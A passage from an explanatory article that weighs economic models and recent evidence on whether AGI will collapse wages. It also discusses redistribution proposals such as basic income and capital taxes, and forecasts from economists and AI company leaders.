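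Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute can replace athletes, since audiences care about human struggle and achievement. Restrepo argues that in such cases enough quality can make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child. His argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for sport. However, a few human-only jobs might not pay well if most of the workforce competed for them.

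### Can wages fall below their level before AGI?

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot lose from AGI. If a small group of them moved to a "no-AGI zone" and worked exactly as people did before AGI, they would produce output worth their old wages. The rest of the economy would lose their current contribution, which equals their current wages. In an efficient economy, no such move can raise total output, so current wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

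This result and the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model can both be true, because Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute rather than from today's economy. His model has no other machines either, so the equivalent in Korinek and Suh's model is an economy in which people do every task without capital. The table compares that economy with today's and with a fully automated one, using Korinek and Suh's numbers and today's capital stock.

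| Per worker | No automation | Today | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Income from capital | 0 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Total income | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Restrepo's guarantee holds because the wage falls only to the level it would have with no automation, but that level is far below today's wage. Smith accepts in an update to his post that wages would collapse suddenly in this model, though not to zero.

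Workers could not earn more by moving to a zone that uses today's technology. To work as they do now, each would need 4.6 units of capital, and each unit would rent for 0.5 because it could earn that much in the automated economy. Each worker would produce 2.1 and owe 2.3 in rent. If they used less capital, the best wage they could pay themselves would be 0.5, the same as outside the zone. Thompson and colleagues likewise note that full automation could be a gain over no automation without being a gain over today's partial automation.

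Even this low guarantee fails if production needs a resource in fixed supply, because workers in the zone would then have to compete with AI for it, as Restrepo acknowledges. In Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed resource, the wage ends up below what people would earn with no machines at all, because they must share the resource with a large stock of machines. Benzell and Fradkin raise the same problem on their economics podcast, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell points out that people could not go back to living off the forest if AI had already used the wood. He adds that investors may stop building the equipment that makes people productive because equipment for AI pays better.

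Restrepo replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from wages and scarce resources would still rise, but that only helps people who own some of those resources. Benzell nevertheless sees about a 70 percent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today. He is far more optimistic than Barnett, though neither derives his odds from a model.

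### Who receives the income?

In the table, full automation raises the income of a household with an average share of the capital from 2.1 to 2.8, while the income of a household that owns no capital falls from 1.4 to 0.5. Replacing the lost wages would at first take about a third of total output. After ten years of growth at 18 percent a year, the long-run rate in Korinek and Suh's model, it would take about 6 percent.

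One way to do this is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, favor a tax-funded basic income if nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. But governments now depend heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, propose relying on consumption taxes as labor income shrinks. Governments would tax the final services that people buy from AI but not the machines that produce more output. Later, if AGI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes, human consumption may become too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. The best tax rate then depends on how much people value the future.

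Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that under full automation, a global and highly progressive tax on capital or its income would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. One reason they give is that many of the best AI companies remain private, so ordinary savers cannot invest in them. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) challenges this conclusion and raises the questions of who really pays such taxes and whether countries can coordinate them.

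A capital tax would also slow growth. In Korinek and Suh's model, taking a fifth of the return on capital would lower long-run growth from 18 to 13 percent a year. That is still very fast, so the tax could leave people without capital much better off.

Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land or minerals, and sharing out the returns. A public fund could own data centers or shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend. Citizens would then have a claim on the income and depend less on each new government's willingness to tax.

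All of these policies require governments to keep caring about people whose work they do not need. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) doubt that they will. Governments build schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and workers can press their demands by withholding their labor. Drago and Laine compare a future with AGI to states that live off oil or minerals, whose rulers can often neglect the population. They argue that governments would have little reason to invest in people if most revenue came from AI companies. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could also make revolt hopeless.

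Drago and Laine's main counterexample is Norway, which saved its oil income in a fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. They conclude that countries need strong institutions, and also want to keep human labor at the center of the economy.

In a comment on *The Intelligence Curse* on the web forum LessWrong, Simon Lermen objects that this history proves little. He argues that Norway and Congo, another of the essay's examples, differ in too many ways to credit Norway's success to institutions alone. He also finds it implausible that AI could do every job without being dangerous in itself.

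The objection weakens the historical evidence more than the argument about incentives. Pensioners are perhaps a better test, since democracies spend heavily on them even though most no longer work. But today's workers pay for those pensions and expect to receive pensions themselves. If hardly anyone's work were needed, pensioners would lose those workers' support, and everyone would depend on the owners of AI continuing to accept the result of a vote.

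## What do pay data, economists and AI companies say so far?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that hourly compensation in the United States rose 1.0 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose 2.1 percent. We can't tell from national averages which path the economy is on, because wages rise at first in most models in which they later collapse. Researchers have therefore looked for AI's effects by comparing jobs where people use it a lot with jobs where they use it little.

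### Pay in the most exposed jobs

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) reports one of the largest effects on pay. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, studied 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Using Anthropic's data on what people do with its AI model, Claude, they counted an occupation as highly exposed if people were using Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. They then compared the change in pay after 2022 in highly exposed occupations with the change in the rest. This method controls for permanent differences between occupations and for shocks that affect all of them equally.

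They found that real pay in the exposed occupations had fallen behind by 6.7 percent, with no significant effect on employment. They describe this as 6.7 percentage points slower wage growth, but their equation compares the average level of pay in 2023–2025 with the level in 2015–2022, so the gap is a total and not an annual rate.

Only 11 of the 321 occupations, with 3.7 percent of workers, count as highly exposed, and the result depends heavily on the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff to 40 percent of an occupation's tasks done with Claude shrinks the gap to 1.9 percent. At 60 percent, the gap is 1.7 percent and no longer statistically significant. Edlich and Slok consider the finding robust because the sign stays negative. But if AI were pushing pay down, we would expect the gap to be largest at the strictest cutoff, and it is smallest there.

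The paper's appendix also lists each occupation's change in pay between 2022 and 2024. Real pay fell in seven of the eleven exposed occupations and rose in four, including customer service, which employs almost half of the workers in all eleven. Weighted by employment, real pay across the eleven rose by about 0.8 percent. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 24.3 percent loss for service workers, appears to be based on a single occupation, medical transcription, where real pay fell by 1.5 percent over those two years.

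Other comparisons find no general effect on pay. A researcher at the Dallas Fed found no overall relationship between AI exposure and wage growth after 2022 across 205 occupations, though the effect varied with how much more an occupation pays experienced workers. *AI and the US labour market*, a European Central Bank study, found that from 2019 to 2025 employment grew more slowly in occupations where AI could easily replace people, but pay in those occupations did not fall behind.

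### Why exposure alone does not predict pay

The effect of automation on an occupation's pay depends on which tasks it removes. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, such as data entry, and kept the ones that required judgment. Fewer people were qualified for the remaining work, so employment fell and pay rose. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that had required expertise and kept mostly manual ones. More people could now do the job, so employment rose and pay fell.

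Edlich and Slok's appendix contains all four possible combinations among the eleven most exposed occupations:

| Occupation | Share of tasks done with Claude | Employment, 2022–2024 | Real pay, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 67% | −14.0% | +3.2% |
| Database architects | 58% | +3.7% | −2.7% |
| Market research analysts | 65% | +7.8% | +2.1% |
| Computer programmers | 75% | −17.2% | −6.1% |

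Data entry keyers resemble the accounting clerks, and database architects resemble the inventory clerks. The other two fit a simpler explanation, that demand for the work rose or fell. But two years of data cannot show that AI caused any of these changes. Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise, if firms stop hiring juniors and the better-paid seniors stay.

Edlich and Slok also cite the consulting firm PwC, which analyzed over a billion job advertisements and found that wages grew significantly faster in roles where AI complements expertise than in roles where AI lowers the skill required. This agrees with Autor and Thompson's theory on pay. But the number of jobs also grew twice as fast in the expert roles, whereas the theory predicts that lower skill requirements should bring more people into a job.

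### The record-low labor share

The labor share was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. The second-quarter figure of 52.8 percent, which the Bureau published in September and many news reports quoted, is out of date. The Bureau has since revised its data back to 2021, and it must have raised that figure, because it now calls 53.0 percent the lowest on record.

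A second measure shows the same thing. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Commerce Department data reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year was on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two percentages differ partly because the Bureau covers only businesses outside farming and adds an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their labor.

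The labor share fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information, to 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). AI may have contributed, but most of the decline happened before anyone could have used generative AI at work. GDN Online lists weaker unions and the move of factory jobs abroad among the causes of the long decline, with automation and possibly AI as more recent ones.

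The latest drop in the labor share does not seem to come from automation either. The Bureau's September figures for all businesses show hourly pay rising at an annual rate of 2.4 percent in the second quarter and output per hour at only 1.2 percent. This conflicts with Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026), which linked the drop to a productivity boom in which output was growing faster than wages. The labor share fell because the prices businesses received rose at a rate of 7.4 percent, which mostly increased profits. Some of those profits may have come from selling chips and computing power for AI, which would lower the labor share even if AI had not replaced any workers.

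### Fewer jobs for young workers

The clearest sign of an effect on work is in hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

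Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

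Base pay did not adjust in the same way. The researchers note in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that base pay leaves out bonuses and shares. It also leaves out anyone who was never hired. A young programmer who takes a worse-paid job elsewhere has lost income, even if employed programmers' pay has not changed.

Critics have proposed causes other than AI. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. It also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Other objections are harder to answer. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, some differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. They therefore call their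 results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

Evidence from other countries is mixed:

- **France:** The central bank, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total employment.
- **Canada:** Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed workers were having more trouble finding jobs in highly exposed occupations, while workers in those occupations were no more likely than others to lose or leave their jobs.
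- **Denmark:** Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

The Danish study has the strongest design because it links each person's AI use to their later earnings. But its surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used chatbots to help with their own work, so it doesn't show what happens when firms give whole projects to AI agents. Comparing users with non-users could also miss the people whom firms never hired. The Canadian result is a reason to be cautious about the American one, since a weak job market for all young people can easily be mistaken for an effect of AI.

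### Are workers moving into physical jobs?

In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if the physical sector's share of employment rises. The ADP data allow a rough estimate of that rise. If the most exposed fifth of occupations began with 20 percent of all employment, its slower growth reduced that share to about 19.6 percent. If physical jobs began with 30 percent and gained all of the difference, their share would have risen to about 30.4 percent, a relative increase of about 1.3 percent. Wages would then fall only if automation had raised output by less than about 1.3 percent.

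Nobody knows exactly how much AI has raised output. The late-2024 survey that Kording and Marinescu cited found that AI saved workers 1.4 percent of their time, which would put the economy close to the dividing line. This calculation assumes the largest possible move into physical work, so it gives no clear sign that AI is lowering the average wage. However, the ADP sample leaves out part-time workers and underrepresents shops, restaurants and hotels, where many people who cannot find office work might go.

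The shift is much larger among young workers. The published growth rates imply that the share of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample who worked in the three least exposed fifths of occupations rose from about 43 percent in 2022 to about 48 percent in 2026. Not all of those jobs are physical, but this is the kind of movement one would look for in Kording and Marinescu's test.

### What economists and AI companies expect

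Economists disagree more about how much these data reveal about the future than about the data themselves. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption of the overall US labor market. Korinek would not expect current data to settle what will happen to wages, because in his model wages can grow normally until shortly before they collapse.

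Daron Acemoglu expects AI to do much less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that it would raise total productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, because firms would find it profitable to automate only about 5 percent of tasks. He also expected it to widen the gap between income from capital and income from labor. His estimate relied on experiments with early chatbots, and AI has become far more capable since. Autor is more hopeful about pay. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he argued that AI could let people without elite training do some of the work of doctors, lawyers and engineers. By the logic of his clerks example, that would raise pay for the people who move up but could lower it for existing experts.

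Many prominent economists think governments should prepare now, whichever forecast is right. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published "We Must Act Now", a statement in which sixteen Nobel laureates and other economists and AI researchers called for preparation for an economic transformation by AI. Economists seem to agree more about productivity than about pay. A chart from Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) shows that most of those surveyed expect AI to raise US labor productivity moderately or substantially.

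Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (March 2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI, though it found tentative signs of slower hiring of young people. The forecast and the study cover different periods, so both could be right, but Amodei's forecast would require a change far larger than any in the data so far.

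Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* that the price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero once AI was powerful enough, and he proposed taxing companies and land to share out the wealth. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he still expected whole classes of jobs to disappear but was confident that people would find new things to do. Both men run companies that gain if investors believe AI can replace a lot of labor. This is a reason to discount their forecasts somewhat, though a warning of mass unemployment also invites regulation.

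In a 2025 French survey, 62 percent of people thought AI put jobs at risk, according to the French treasury (DG Trésor) paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), which cites the survey. Genre and Parpais, of the Banque de France, report that some 7,000 French firms surveyed in early 2026 on the whole expected AI to have only a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

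### How soon could larger effects arrive?

Forecasters now expect highly capable AI much sooner than they used to. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one AI company. If firms could use such systems immediately, the timing would resemble Korinek and Suh's five-year path to AGI, in which wages collapse after about three years.

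Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that the economy will move that fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how quickly people and organizations change. The French survey supports this. Two thirds of firms with at least 20 employees were already using generative AI, mainly in support functions, and Genre and Parpais concluded that the harder problem was turning that use into lasting improvements. But new firms can build their operations around AI from the start, so workers at existing firms may not be protected for long by their employers' slowness to change.

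The best-known earlier estimate shows how much technical ability and actual adoption can differ. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged by hand whether computers could take over 70 occupations, then used an algorithm to extend those judgments to 702. They estimated what was technically possible and did not predict how many jobs would disappear. Many readers took the figure as a forecast of mass unemployment, but US employers have since added roughly 20 million jobs.

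Frey and Osborne estimated a 99 percent chance that the work of telemarketers, data entry keyers, insurance underwriters and freight agents could be automated. According to Edlich and Slok's appendix, between 2022 and 2024 employment fell by 31 percent among telemarketers and 14 percent among data entry keyers, but rose by 2 percent among underwriters and 5 percent among freight agents. Real pay rose in all four occupations.
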